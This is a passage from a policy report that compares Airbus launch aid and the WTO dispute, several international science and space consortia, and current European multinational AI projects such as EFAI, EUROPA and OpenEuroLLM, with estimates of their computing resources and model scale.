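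Later economists looked beyond this one aircraft. Klepper pointed to exchange-rate guarantees as another form of support for the German partner, which paid its workers in marks while Airbus sold in dollars. Neven and Seabright (1995), in *European Industrial Policy*, treated the Airbus programme as a test of industrial policy in general. These economists also used simulations fitted to the industry, which meant imagining a market without Airbus.

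### Prices after the 1992 agreement

In *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, Irwin and Pavcnik (2001) instead used recorded prices and sales to study the effects of the limits on government support that the United States and the European Community agreed to in 1992.

The agreement followed a dispute over the A320. Air India had cancelled an order for Boeing 757s after Airbus offered it steep discounts, and the American government threatened tariffs. The agreement allowed governments to pay directly for no more than 33 per cent of an aircraft's development cost. They could not subsidise production, could give only limited help with financing sales, and had to report their support in detail. Airbus had to make repayments as it sold each aircraft instead of waiting until the end of the loan. This made large discounts less attractive, since part of the sale price now went back to the governments.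 The agreement also limited indirect support, such as benefits from military research, which was the European complaint about Boeing.

Irwin and Pavcnik compared aircraft prices from 1985 onwards and found that they were about 3.7 per cent higher after the 1992 agreement, allowing for economic growth, oil prices, market concentration and the general trend. Boeing's prices rose about as much as Airbus's. The increase is consistent with a 5 per cent rise in the cost of building each aircraft. Airlines had therefore probably been receiving part of the subsidies through lower prices, and lost some of that benefit when governments cut back. Because the study only compares prices before and after the agreement, something else that changed around 1992 could have raised them, and Irwin and Pavcnik acknowledge that they cannot fully isolate the agreement's effect.

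Before the A380 had flown, they also used their estimates to predict its effect on the market. Airbus had designed it to compete with Boeing's 747, and they calculated that it could cut the 747's share of large long-range aircraft by up to 14.8 percentage points. It would take an even larger share from Airbus's own A330 and A340. A new product draws customers from the products most like it, including the same company's. The consortium that Tan and colleagues propose might include Mistral and Cohere, which already sell models to companies and governments that want an alternative to American suppliers. Those customers would be the easiest for the consortium to win, so it could take more business from its own members than from OpenAI.

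### The WTO dispute and the truce

The 1992 agreement did not end the dispute. In 2004 the United States challenged European support for Airbus at the WTO. The EU responded with its own case, arguing that Boeing had gained unfairly from subsidies and from American space and military contracts, according to the Ukrainian news report *ЕС бессрочно продлил приостановление пошлин в торговом споре между Boeing и Airbus* (UNN).

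Under WTO rules, a government loan is a subsidy if the borrower gets better terms than it could have got on the market. Another country can act against the subsidy if it favours particular companies or industries and harms that country's own. In the case against the EU (DS316), the judges compared launch aid with what a commercial lender would have charged for taking the same risk. Airbus had paid less, so it had received a benefit, even on loans it repaid in full. The judges also found that the support had cost Boeing sales. They did not have to weigh Boeing's losses against the savings to airlines, which made up most of the gains in Baldwin and Krugman's study.

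American Compass (2023), a group that favours industrial policy, agrees that governments lent on better than commercial terms. It puts total launch aid subsidies at more than $22 billion by 2018. If that figure counts the full sums lent, it overstates the subsidy, because governments got some of the money back.

The WTO also ruled against some of the American support for Boeing, and it allowed each side to retaliate. The United States placed tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods, according to Travel Extra's *US Government imposes 180 day pause on aircraft import tariffs*. In 2020, about sixteen years into the dispute, the EU followed with tariffs on €3.7 billion (about $4 billion) of American goods.

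In 2021 the two sides suspended these tariffs for five years. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that in return both sides had promised to finance aircraft makers only on market terms, according to dpa-AFX's *US-EU Trade Deal At Risk Over EIB Loan To Airbus* (2026). Travel Extra's *EU extends tariff waiver on US aircraft and parts* reported that the European suspension was due to expire on 11 July 2026. The EU extended it indefinitely that summer.

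In June 2026 the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, announced €3 billion of finance for research at Airbus, its largest commitment to the company. Greer said in October that the loan put the truce at risk and that his office had received no details of it. He spoke of a single record loan, but the bank's *EIB commits €3 billion to Airbus to boost Europe’s industrial base* (2026) describes a first loan of €1 billion within the larger commitment. An EU spokesperson replied that Brussels was "fully committed" to the 2021 deal, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026).

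In mid-November Marek Mora, a vice-president of the bank, told the Slovak news agency TASR that the loan's terms were entirely standard. He knew of no formal American step against it and thought the complaint had more to do with the pre-election atmosphere (TASR's *Mora*). Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right without seeing the interest rate and the security Airbus provided.

### Trade rules for an AI consortium

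Launch aid for an AI laboratory would run into the same difficulty. Governments would offer it because private lenders had refused or had asked for too much, which is also what would make it a subsidy in WTO terms. A consortium could reduce the risk of that finding by borrowing part of the money from private lenders on the same terms and publishing them. It would then have to find willing lenders, and if there were plenty, it would need governments less. Help other than cheap loans could also count as a subsidy. Tan and colleagues suggest giving consortium members preferential access to public computers and datasets, which can be a benefit in the same sense if a company would normally have to pay for it.

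The WTO's detailed subsidy rules apply to goods, however, and a laboratory that sells access to a model over the internet is usually providing a service. The separate agreement on services has no comparable general limit on subsidies. A government may still have to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own, but only in sectors where it has promised to do so. The rules on goods could apply if a government gave its car makers cheap access to the model, since a foreign competitor could argue that this subsidised the cars.

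Weaker rules for services would give a consortium limited protection. During the A320 dispute, the United States considered acting under Section 301, a law that lets it retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. Washington could also threaten tariffs over a subsidised AI service, and those tariffs could fall on member states' exporters that have nothing to do with AI. A WTO case would also be slow. If judges took as long over an AI model as they did over Airbus, customers would have stopped using the model many years before the ruling.

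### Applying the aircraft studies to AI

Before the current interest in AI, Seabright noted in *National and European Champions* that Airbus's success had led many observers, particularly in France, to recommend the same policy for other industries. He asked whether the lessons would carry over.

The simulations are of limited help for AI. Baldwin and Krugman could fit their model to prices, sales and market shares because both aircraft were already in service, but no such figures exist for a proposed laboratory. They could also assume that each aircraft would sell for well over a decade with only minor changes, whereas AI models go out of date much faster. In their simulation, each company learned only from its own production. AI developers also learn from one another's papers and open weights, so the same method would probably exaggerate the leaders' advantage.

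The studies also assumed that Airbus could build an aircraft that airlines would buy. For an AI consortium, the main uncertainty is whether it can build a product that people want, and this can reverse the result. In the two-company example, Europe came out $0.4 billion ahead when its airlines bought 40 per cent of the aircraft. Suppose the European company has only an even chance of producing an aircraft that anyone wants, and loses the whole $5 billion if it fails. The government would then lose $3 billion on average, while European airlines would save an average of $0.7 billion. Lower prices would fall far short of justifying the project, and its supporters would need other reasons, such as security of supply.

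The WTO's findings are better evidence about Airbus than about whether others could repeat its success. The judges found that Boeing lost sales because of launch aid. The aid could only have had that effect by helping Airbus compete, so the ruling against the European governments also supports their claim that the policy worked commercially. But the judges examined loans to a company that had already succeeded. Too few Mercure airliners were sold to hurt competitors, so nobody brought a WTO case over that aircraft.

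## What other joint technology projects show

Governments and companies have also shared the cost of physics laboratories, rockets, satellites, computers and brain research. These projects range from CERN, which has lasted more than seventy years, to Unidata, a computer alliance that broke up after about two years. Nearly all of them began with able engineers and political support, so neither explains much of the difference in results. Success seems to have depended more on how the members paid, who could give orders and whether everyone had agreed on what to build.

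### CERN and payment in cash

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), restricts the laboratory to basic research, forbids work for military purposes and requires it to make its results public. The treaty also lists the particular accelerators the founding states agreed to build and their energies.

CERN's members pay mainly in money rather than equipment, in proportion to their average national income over the latest three years with available figures. The 25 current members owe about 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026. Germany's share is 20.4 per cent, Britain's 15.1 per cent and Estonia's less than 0.2 per cent.

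Each member state has one vote in CERN's governing council. A simple majority is enough for most decisions, but the council tries to get close to unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. The states that pay the most have more influence than their single votes suggest. For example, the Finance Committee could recommend CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) to the council only if a majority of states, together paying at least 51 per cent of all contributions, supported it. Germany, Britain, France and Italy together pay 58 per cent, so they could have blocked the recommendation.

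A Director-General runs CERN's laboratory near Geneva, and the staff may not take instructions from any government. But CERN tracks where its contracts go. It divides each country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget, and any member that scores below 1.00 is "poorly balanced" under CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses*. A firm from such a country that bids slightly above the lowest offer may get the chance to match it. This spreads contracts among members without raising the price CERN pays.

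CERN still overran its budget on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its largest accelerator. In 2001 its managers revealed that the LHC would cost 850 million francs more than the planned 2.6 billion. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) lists the causes, including more expensive magnets, unplanned prototypes, a computing network and trouble digging a cavern. When the members approved the LHC in 1996, they had also cut CERN's budget by 900 million francs, which left no reserve for unexpected costs. An external review later called for such a reserve and detailed spending records, according to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002).

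Physics Today's *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC* reported that CERN's managers planned to save about 500 million francs over eight years by running an older accelerator for fewer hours and cutting fellowships and research. They planned to cover most of the rest by paying off the LHC later. The LHC started in 2008, three years late, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. Because one council controlled the whole budget, it could cut smaller programmes to rescue the LHC. Physicists on those programmes resented this, and one told Physics Today that only half of his colleagues wanted to work on the LHC.

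The treaty has not guaranteed CERN's funding. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. CERN now wants to build a larger collider for about €16 billion, and Germany's research ministry said in 2024 that it could not afford its expected share of €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation*. CERN's council expects to decide on the collider around 2028, and WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) predicted that the funding negotiations would be difficult.

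### ITER and payment in parts

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is also based on a treaty. It is meant to show that fusion can release much more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. ITER's *Governance week* (2026) lists the seven members as China, the EU (through Euratom), India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed the treaty in 2006. Europe, as the host, covers about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each. The members provide roughly nine-tenths of these contributions as finished parts rather than cash.

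Each ITER member has its own agency, which orders parts mostly from its own industry and delivers them to the site. Europe's is Fusion for Energy in Barcelona (e2-news, *Switzerland is back playing a full role in European fusion energy research*). All the members wanted their companies to learn the most difficult techniques, so they divided up even single components. European firms took on five of the nine sectors of the steel vessel at the reactor's core and Korean firms the other four, while Europe and Japan shared the largest magnets. At Airbus, by contrast, each task was done once and in one place. ITER's council needs unanimity for the most important decisions, and its director-general has little control over contracts signed by the members' agencies.

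ITER's members originally expected to start the reactor in 2016 and spend about €5 billion on construction. They have since changed the schedule several times. In 2016 they moved the start to December 2025, five years later than the plan then in force, and ITER's council asked for another €4 billion, according to a news report reposted by Energy Bulletin. In 2024 ITER dropped the 2025 start-up test. It now plans to begin research in 2034, at a further cost of €5 billion, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*.

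Nobody can give an exact total cost for ITER, because each member keeps its own record of what its parts cost. In 2018 an American energy official put the total at $65 billion, nearly three times ITER's own estimate, but ITER defended its figure. The partners in Airbus similarly hid their costs from one another, but they at least had a price for each part.

Some of the delay came directly from joining parts made by different suppliers. The edges of the first vessel sectors did not match closely enough for welding, and technicians also had to repair cracked cooling pipes. The pandemic and the novelty of the machine also contributed, and a project run by a single government might have been late too.

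ITER has done better recently. In 2024 and 2025 it was slightly ahead of its new schedule and had spent less than planned, according to ITER (2025), and its council again welcomed the progress (ITER, 2026). In May 2026 workers lowered the fifth section of the reactor vessel into place, Nuclear Engineering International reported. But ITER is measuring itself against a plan it drew up in 2024, after most of the delay had happened. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, has also criticised Fusion for Energy for failing to track the risks of its reorganisation and its heavy use of outside contractors, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

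### Geographic return in European space

In the 1960s, European governments set up an organisation to build a rocket called Europa. Britain made the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, and nobody had real authority over the whole project. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and the governments abandoned it in 1973.

The European Space Agency (ESA) replaced that organisation and a sister body for space science in 1975. It was set up by treaty, and each of its 23 members has one vote. All members pay for the science programme in proportion to national income. They choose how much to contribute to optional programmes, such as rockets, and only those taking part in a programme can vote on it. Companies do most of the building, but the treaty requires ESA to keep enough in-house expertise to prepare and supervise the work.

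Industrial policy is among the agency's official purposes, as the English text of the convention in Tax-Fin-Lex's *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske vesoljske agencije* (2024) confirms. ESA pursues it through geographic return, the rule that a member's firms receive contracts in proportion to what the member pays in. The measure resembles CERN's:

return coefficient = country's share of contract value ÷ country's share of contributions

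Suppose Belgium pays 10 per cent of a programme with €1 billion of contracts, and Belgian firms win €70 million of that work. Belgium's coefficient is 0.7, so ESA has to steer more work to Belgian firms. If one of them then charges €25 million for a part that an Italian firm would have made for €20 million, the programme pays an extra €5 million to raise Belgium's share of the contracts.

Ministers like the rule because they can promise their parliaments that the money will come back as jobs at home. It also helps small countries build up a space industry. In November 2025, ESA's members pledged a record €22.1 billion for the next three years, which they might not have done if most of the contracts had gone to France, Germany and Italy. But the rule weakens competition, because a firm can count on work that its government has in effect bought for it. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime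 minister, recommended phasing out geographic return in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. The rule's overall cost is uncertain because nobody can observe what the same contracts would have cost in open competition.

ESA's first rocket, Ariane, succeeded despite geographic return. France paid more than 60 per cent of the development cost, and its national space agency managed the whole programme. Ariane first flew in 1979, and by the 1990s it was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites. Its latest successor, Ariane 6, first flew in July 2024, four years late. By then the American company SpaceX had used reusable rockets to cut launch prices. SpaceX makes most of its parts itself and can choose where to make them.

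### Intelsat and votes in proportion to use

Intelsat, which some writers have proposed as a model for an AI project, built and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. Eleven countries signed its first agreements in August 1964. Governments signed one, and the telecommunications operators they had chosen signed another and put up the money. The American operator, a private company called Comsat, held 61 per cent of the shares and managed the satellites. Comsat could block any decision, but to pass an important one it needed the support of operators with another 12.5 per cent.

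The other countries accepted these terms because only the United States could then supply and launch such satellites, but they insisted that the agreements be temporary. Permanent agreements, signed in 1971 and in force from 1973, tied ownership to use. An operator that carried a tenth of the traffic contributed about a tenth of the capital and had about a tenth of the votes on the board. No operator could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the satellites. Intelsat gradually took over the management from Comsat, and by the early 1980s the American share had fallen to about a quarter as other countries made more calls.

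American firms won most of the early contracts, which the Europeans resented. The United States also agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, only if its owners did not use it to compete with Intelsat. This was one reason France wanted Ariane. Middle powers that joined an AI consortium led by the United States could expect similar conditions. Intelsat shows that they might loosen these conditions later if the founding agreement had an end date and the members' shares followed their use.

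Intelsat had an easier commercial start than most consortia. NASA had already tested the technology, and Intelsat's owners were telephone companies that needed the capacity and could charge callers for it. Intelsat eventually had more than 100 members. It became a private company in 2001, after other satellite firms and undersea cables had taken much of its business.

### Two alliances that broke down or changed course

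Unidata also had customers, but the partnership broke up. In 1973 CII of France, Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands agreed to develop a common range of computers to compete with IBM, which had more than half of the European market. They remained separate companies, paid for their own work and divided the models among themselves, with Philips making the smallest. All three had to agree on decisions.

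CII depended on the French government, which had created it in 1966 to make France less reliant on American computers. But one of its main shareholders, the electrical group CGE, disliked the Unidata alliance because CGE competed with Siemens in other markets. In May 1975 the government decided to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, a French firm under American control. Siemens and Philips had no say in this, and the alliance dissolved by the end of the year. CII took its engineers and its part of the computer range with it. Philips gave up large computers, and Siemens later bought them from Fujitsu. The wing designers had stayed in Airbus after Britain left because their employer was free to do so, whereas the French government controlled CII.

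The Human Brain Project ran for its full ten years, from 2013 to 2023, but not as its founders had intended. The EU and participating countries funded it through research grants, which it had to renew every few years. Stix (2021) reports about 444 full-time staff at 116 universities and research centres, and a budget of €89 million for the two years to March 2018. The project's first leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. Many of his colleagues thought far too little was known about the brain to do this.

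The dispute over the Human Brain Project became public in July 2014, after its leaders had dropped research on thinking and behaviour from the core programme. More than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter, and several hundred others soon added their names. They called the project's aims too narrow and complained that the people who distributed the money also received some of it. A mediation committee largely agreed in 2015. A broader board replaced the three-man executive committee, and the project turned towards brain atlases, data and computing tools that other researchers could use. It spent about €600 million in total and did not simulate a human brain.

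Many of the tools are useful, so the project was not a complete failure. But the Commission had chosen a goal that much of the field did not believe in. An AI institute that looks for new methods could face the same dispute, because AI researchers disagree just as strongly about which methods will work.

### Which features go with success

The table compares the projects on four features that might explain their results. It lists Europa and Ariane separately because ESA changed the arrangement so much between them.

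| Project | Manager with authority over the whole | Members mainly paid in | Agreed product | Paying customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Yes | Cash | Yes | No | Leading laboratory, with some overruns |
| ITER | Weak | Parts | Yes | No | Eighteen years late so far |
| Europa | No | Parts | Yes | No | Abandoned |
| Ariane | Yes | Cash, with geographic return | Yes | Yes | Led its market for years |
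| Intelsat | Yes | Cash | Yes | Yes | Profitable worldwide network |
| Unidata | No | Each firm's own work | Yes | Yes | Dissolved after two years |
| Human Brain Project | Yes, but disputed | Cash | No | No | Useful tools, original aim dropped |

The presence of a strong manager is the factor that best matches the projects' results. Europa and Ariane are the most informative pair, because several of the same countries built both within about a decade. However, the two projects differed in more than management, since Ariane's engineers had learned from Europa's failures and France was willing to pay for most of the work. A government that pays 60 per cent of a project's cost can insist on managing it, but in a consortium of middle powers of similar size, there may be no government that can.

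Cash helps because the manager can move it to where it is most needed, but contributions of equipment can also work. Universities and national laboratories built much of the LHC's detectors for CERN, and the detectors worked. Those institutes wanted to use the finished machine for their own research, so they had a strong reason to make their parts fit. Members of an AI laboratory could similarly contribute time on their national supercomputers. That could work for testing models or preparing data, but not for pre-training.

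Agreeing on a product does not seem to be enough for a joint project to succeed, since ITER, Europa and Unidata all did so and still struggled. Paying customers matter mainly to a consortium that wants to compete with companies. CERN has none and does not need them, because physicists can judge its work without buying it.

Seven projects with four features each cannot prove any of this. Many other explanations fit the table equally well, and technical difficulty is one of the strongest. Nobody had built a fusion reactor like ITER before, whereas Intelsat started with satellites that already worked. Rating a manager as strong or weak is also partly a judgement, and it is easier to call a manager strong once the project has succeeded. All seven projects are well known because they did remarkably well or badly, so joint projects with middling results are missing.

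### How often large projects overrun

Larger samples show how common overruns are, although they cover few international laboratories. The best-known work is by the Danish economist Bent Flyvbjerg. In 2002 he and two colleagues published a study of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. They compared each project's final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation. Nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28 per cent overall, 45 per cent for rail and 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels. The LHC's overrun of 33 per cent was within the range of these averages.

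*How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) draws on more than 16,000 projects of over twenty types in 136 countries. Only 8.5 per cent met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. The average cost overrun was 120 per cent for nuclear power stations, 73 per cent for IT projects and 1 per cent for solar power. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute the good record of solar farms to repetition, since builders install the same panel thousands of times and get better at it.

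The samples are not random because the researchers could include only projects with usable records. Some construction specialists object that early estimates are too rough to serve as a baseline, and they find much smaller overruns when they measure from the signed contract. Most of the projects belonged to a single country, so the data cannot show whether consortia overrun more than other projects. The data suggest, though, that part of ITER's trouble would have occurred even without seven members.

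An AI laboratory would combine very different kinds of project. Its data centre would consist largely of identical racks of chips, so building it would be more like building a solar farm than ITER, although the power supply and the building could be late. Its research would be much harder to budget for, as the LHC's magnet prototypes were. A laboratory that kept to its budget could still deliver an outdated model.

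### Whether to copy CERN's treaty

Hoos and Irgens draw a more confident lesson from CERN than these cases support. They call the model "a proven blueprint" for ambitious scientific collaboration, partly because of its treaty and purely public funding. But ITER also has a treaty and public money, and it has done much worse. The treaty probably helped CERN in combination with cash contributions and a director who could run the whole laboratory.

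CERN is mostly publicly funded, but it can also accept private gifts. Its convention allows the Director-General to accept them if the council has delegated that power and the conditions attached fit CERN's purposes. In December 2025 CERN announced that private donors had pledged €860 million towards the next collider, about 5 per cent of its cost. They were the first private donors to support one of its flagship projects.

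*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) keeps CERN's name but rejects much of its model. The paper argues that a new treaty organisation would take years to set up, which is too slow given the pace of AI. It also wants the institution to take private investment, develop commercial applications, license its models and pay salaries that compete with those of companies. The institution would give programme directors money and freedom to pursue risky ideas for five to seven years, as the American defence research agency DARPA does, rather than agree in advance what to build. The paper would accept a success rate of only about 10 per cent if the successes were important enough.

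For a legal form, they prefer a Joint Undertaking, an EU body that runs a research programme, often with industry. Their example is EuroHPC, which began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But a quick legal start does not guarantee a capable organisation. They also cite the EU's auditors, who reported that EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, after missing its recruitment target. Fusion for Energy, which the auditors criticised over ITER, is also a Joint Undertaking.

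CERN began under a provisional agreement, which governments signed in February 1952 to plan the laboratory. They opened the full convention for signature in July 1953, and it entered into force in September 1954. The first accelerator began operating in 1957, about five years after the provisional agreement. Intelsat moved much faster because Comsat had ordered its first satellite before the other countries signed. The satellite launched in April 1965, eight months after the founding agreements and nearly eight years before the permanent ones came into force. An AI consortium could likewise begin under a temporary agreement and negotiate the full treaty later, but it would get results as quickly as Intelsat did only if one of its members already had a laboratory able to do the work.

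## What multinational AI projects have done so far

Several governments already fund AI projects together, most of them in Europe. By early December 2026 they had promised up to about €10 billion of public money, but the main model produced by the current projects was far too small to compete with the leading commercial ones. Press reports often fail to distinguish between funding announced, funding paid, computing time received, and models released. A project may have been promised a lot of money without having released a model.

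### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the closest yet to a jointly owned AI laboratory, though it is still mostly at the planning stage. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the support of the European Commission. The Élysée's official announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a plan to combine public computing capacity with private investment.

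The French president's office values the first phase at more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years. Super Express, a Polish newspaper, attributes the whole €800 million to AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, whereas Libnanews lists the two only among the founding partners. The private contribution includes cash, computing time and help from engineers, and the founders have not disclosed how much of it is cash. Even if it were all cash, it would average €160 million a year, far less than the nearly €12 billion a year (€35 billion over three years) that the Centre for Future Generations wants for its "CERN for AI".

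AMD also has a commercial interest in the project. It competes with Nvidia, whose chips most AI researchers use, and it would benefit if a prominent laboratory wrote software for AMD chips instead. Its engineers could be very useful to EFAI, but mainly to researchers using AMD machines.

The seven states plan to set up two bodies. A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form through which EU members run digital projects together, would pool their computing capacity and own the laboratory. The laboratory would be a non-profit company that hires the researchers, chooses the projects and divides the computing time among them. Formally, this would give the laboratory's managers more control than ITER's director-general has over the reactor's parts. But each state would decide how much computing time to supply.

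Neither body existed at the launch, so the laboratory cannot have received any money yet. It also had no director. A committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose one and advise on the first research topics and the rules for allocating the public computing time. The founders hope to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027. According to Libnanews, they have not decided which sites will provide the computing time or which licences the laboratory will use to publish its results. The licences could cause disagreement, because the founders want both open science and new companies that exploit the research.

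### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

The seven governments are studying whether to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip that developers use to train AI models. A year has 8,760 hours, so the offer is equivalent to:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running all year

In practice, the states would need more chips than this, because some are always under repair or idle between jobs. If the chips were in use 85 per cent of the time, EFAI would need about 13,400.

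The American company xAI had about 200,000 AI chips at its Colossus site in Memphis in 2025, and leading developers have built larger sites since. EFAI would have at most 6 per cent as many chips as Colossus had then. *Sovereign Compute*, by aicentral, reports that the French company Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. Seven governments would together give EFAI slightly fewer chips than Mistral's data centre has.

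It would still be a large commitment for the governments. Axner (2026), in *EuroHPC AI Factories*, counted 30,324 GPUs in the EuroHPC supercomputers in January and another 27,104 on the way. EFAI's GPU hours would take up a fifth of the combined capacity. The governments could also use national machines outside EuroHPC, but other scientists would probably still notice that they had less computing time.

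How much researchers can do with a given number of chip hours depends on which chips they use and where those chips are. On paper, Nvidia's recent B200 chip performs about seven times as many AI calculations per hour as the A100, which several European supercomputers still use. Researchers could use 100 million hours spread across ten computing centres for many medium-sized experiments, but they could not combine them into one large training run.

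The offer could still support serious research. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3, a strong open-weight model released in December 2024. EFAI would have about 36 times that many GPU-hours each year, although DeepSeek's figure excludes its earlier experiments. An institute that looks for new methods needs compute mainly for experiments, so 11,400 chips would suit EFAI's stated purpose much better than an attempt to rival OpenAI.

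The computing time also makes the €1 billion headline figure harder to interpret. At €2 an hour, the states' offer would be worth €1 billion over five years, before counting the private contribution. The headline figure must therefore leave out much of the public computing time or value it at less than €2 an hour.

### EUROPA

EUROPA is further along, because it has a team, machines and a deadline. It won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the European Commission launched in February 2026 to find one group to build a European frontier model. The planned model will be openly available, cover all 24 official EU languages and have more than 400 billion parameters, or weights, a rough measure of its size (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). EuroHPC JU (2026) wanted the winner's model to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks.

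The rules required a private company to lead each bid and applicants to have built models with more than 100 billion parameters, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. EUROPA's leader is Domyn, a Milan company that sells AI systems to banks, governments and heavy industry. Its partners include Fraunhofer, a large German network of applied research institutes. The Commission announced the result on 19 June, about four months after opening the competition and a few weeks later than planned.

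The prize is the use of up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. By number of GPUs, EUROPA's share is about 760 of those installed in January 2026, or 1,440 once the additional ones arrive. Over a year they would provide between 6.6 and 12.6 million GPU-hours.

That could be enough to train a model of the planned size. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but took only 2.8 million GPU hours to train, partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each piece of text. EuroHPC encouraged applicants to use the same design. EUROPA might therefore match what DeepSeek achieved in 2024, but it would release its model two and a half years later, when the best systems will be far better. Reaching 400 billion parameters is the easier of the organisers' two goals.

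Domyn may contribute more computing power than the public does. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* reports that it has its own cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are newer than most of those in the public machines. In August 2026 the company raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90 per cent of it as debt, to expand its Colosseum supercomputer in southern Italy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt*). Unlike an aircraft maker with launch aid, Domyn has to repay that debt whether or not the model succeeds. EUROPA is closer to a private project with public help than to a laboratory that governments own and direct.

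Domyn's founder, Uljan Sharka, told the *Financial Times* in October that training had begun on public supercomputers and that he would present the model in June 2027, according to Portfolio's *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (2026). He said that Europe had the necessary technology and lacked only investment. He also criticised European executives for preferring Silicon Valley suppliers, and Domyn would benefit directly if that preference changed.

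The Commission awarded its whole prize to one team, EUROPA, and aicentral objects that nothing would replace EUROPA if it failed. Splitting the prize between two winners would have reduced that risk but left each with only a few hundred chips. Requiring EUROPA to publish its intermediate results would allow another team to continue the work without dividing the chips.

### The models that came out

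BigScience, a loose international group with modest means, built a model about as large as GPT-3, the OpenAI model that had set the standard in 2020. More than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries took part between 2021 and 2022. The company Hugging Face coordinated them, and French public research bodies granted computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. The model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters, and BigScience trained it on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The group released BLOOM in July 2022 for anyone to download.

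BLOOM performed poorly for its size. Later in 2022, researchers at Stanford University tested 30 models under the same conditions. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, BLOOM answered about 30 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best OpenAI model in the comparison scored 57 per cent. Google had already reported 69 per cent for PaLM, a model that outsiders could not yet use.

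BigScience was also unlucky with its timing. It began the main training run in March 2022, and later that month researchers at DeepMind showed that models of this size needed far more text than developers had been giving them. By their rule of thumb, BLOOM should have been trained on about ten times as much text as it was. BigScience had a fixed grant, so it couldn't start again as a company with spare chips might have.

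OpenEuroLLM is the closest current successor to BigScience. It began in February 2025, led by Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, and includes universities, companies and computing centres from nine countries. Its 20 partners share a total budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*, with €20.65 million coming from the EU. That averages about €620,000 a year per partner over the project's three years, enough for a handful of researchers.

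OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* scheduled the first models for 31 July 2026. The project had released some small reference models by March, but its first official model, Prelude 9B, came out on 2 December, about four months after that date. The team trained the nine-billion-parameter model with 1,024 chips on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes it as a base model that predicts the next piece of text. The team has not yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, and warns against using it as a chatbot.

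A common rule of thumb gives the number of calculations needed to train such a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training Prelude on about 10 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) works out at 5.5 × 10²³ calculations, and training BLOOM on 366 billion works out at 3.9 × 10²³. So in four years the training compute behind Europe's best-known multinational models grew by only about 40 per cent, while the compute used for leading commercial models grew many times over. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations for GPT-4, released in March 2023, which is nearly 40 times as many as Prelude needed.

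OpenEuroLLM reports that Prelude is among the strongest of the open models it tested in several languages, and competitive in English with other fully open models of similar size. But GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) points out that the consortium chose the comparison models itself. The scores also don't compare Prelude with the best commercial models of December 2026, which can hold long conversations, use software tools and write complex programs. Prelude does none of this, so a meaningful comparison would have to wait at least for the version that follows instructions.

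The German model Soofi S shows why outside checks matter. A purely German consortium released the model, which has about 32 billion parameters, in July 2026. Other developers examined the published training data and found reworded questions from a science exam that the consortium had used to test the model. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium removed the exam from its evaluation, and the ranking of the models did not change. Outsiders caught the mistake only because the data was public. OpenEuroLLM has published the data for most of Prelude's training, but not yet for the final phase.

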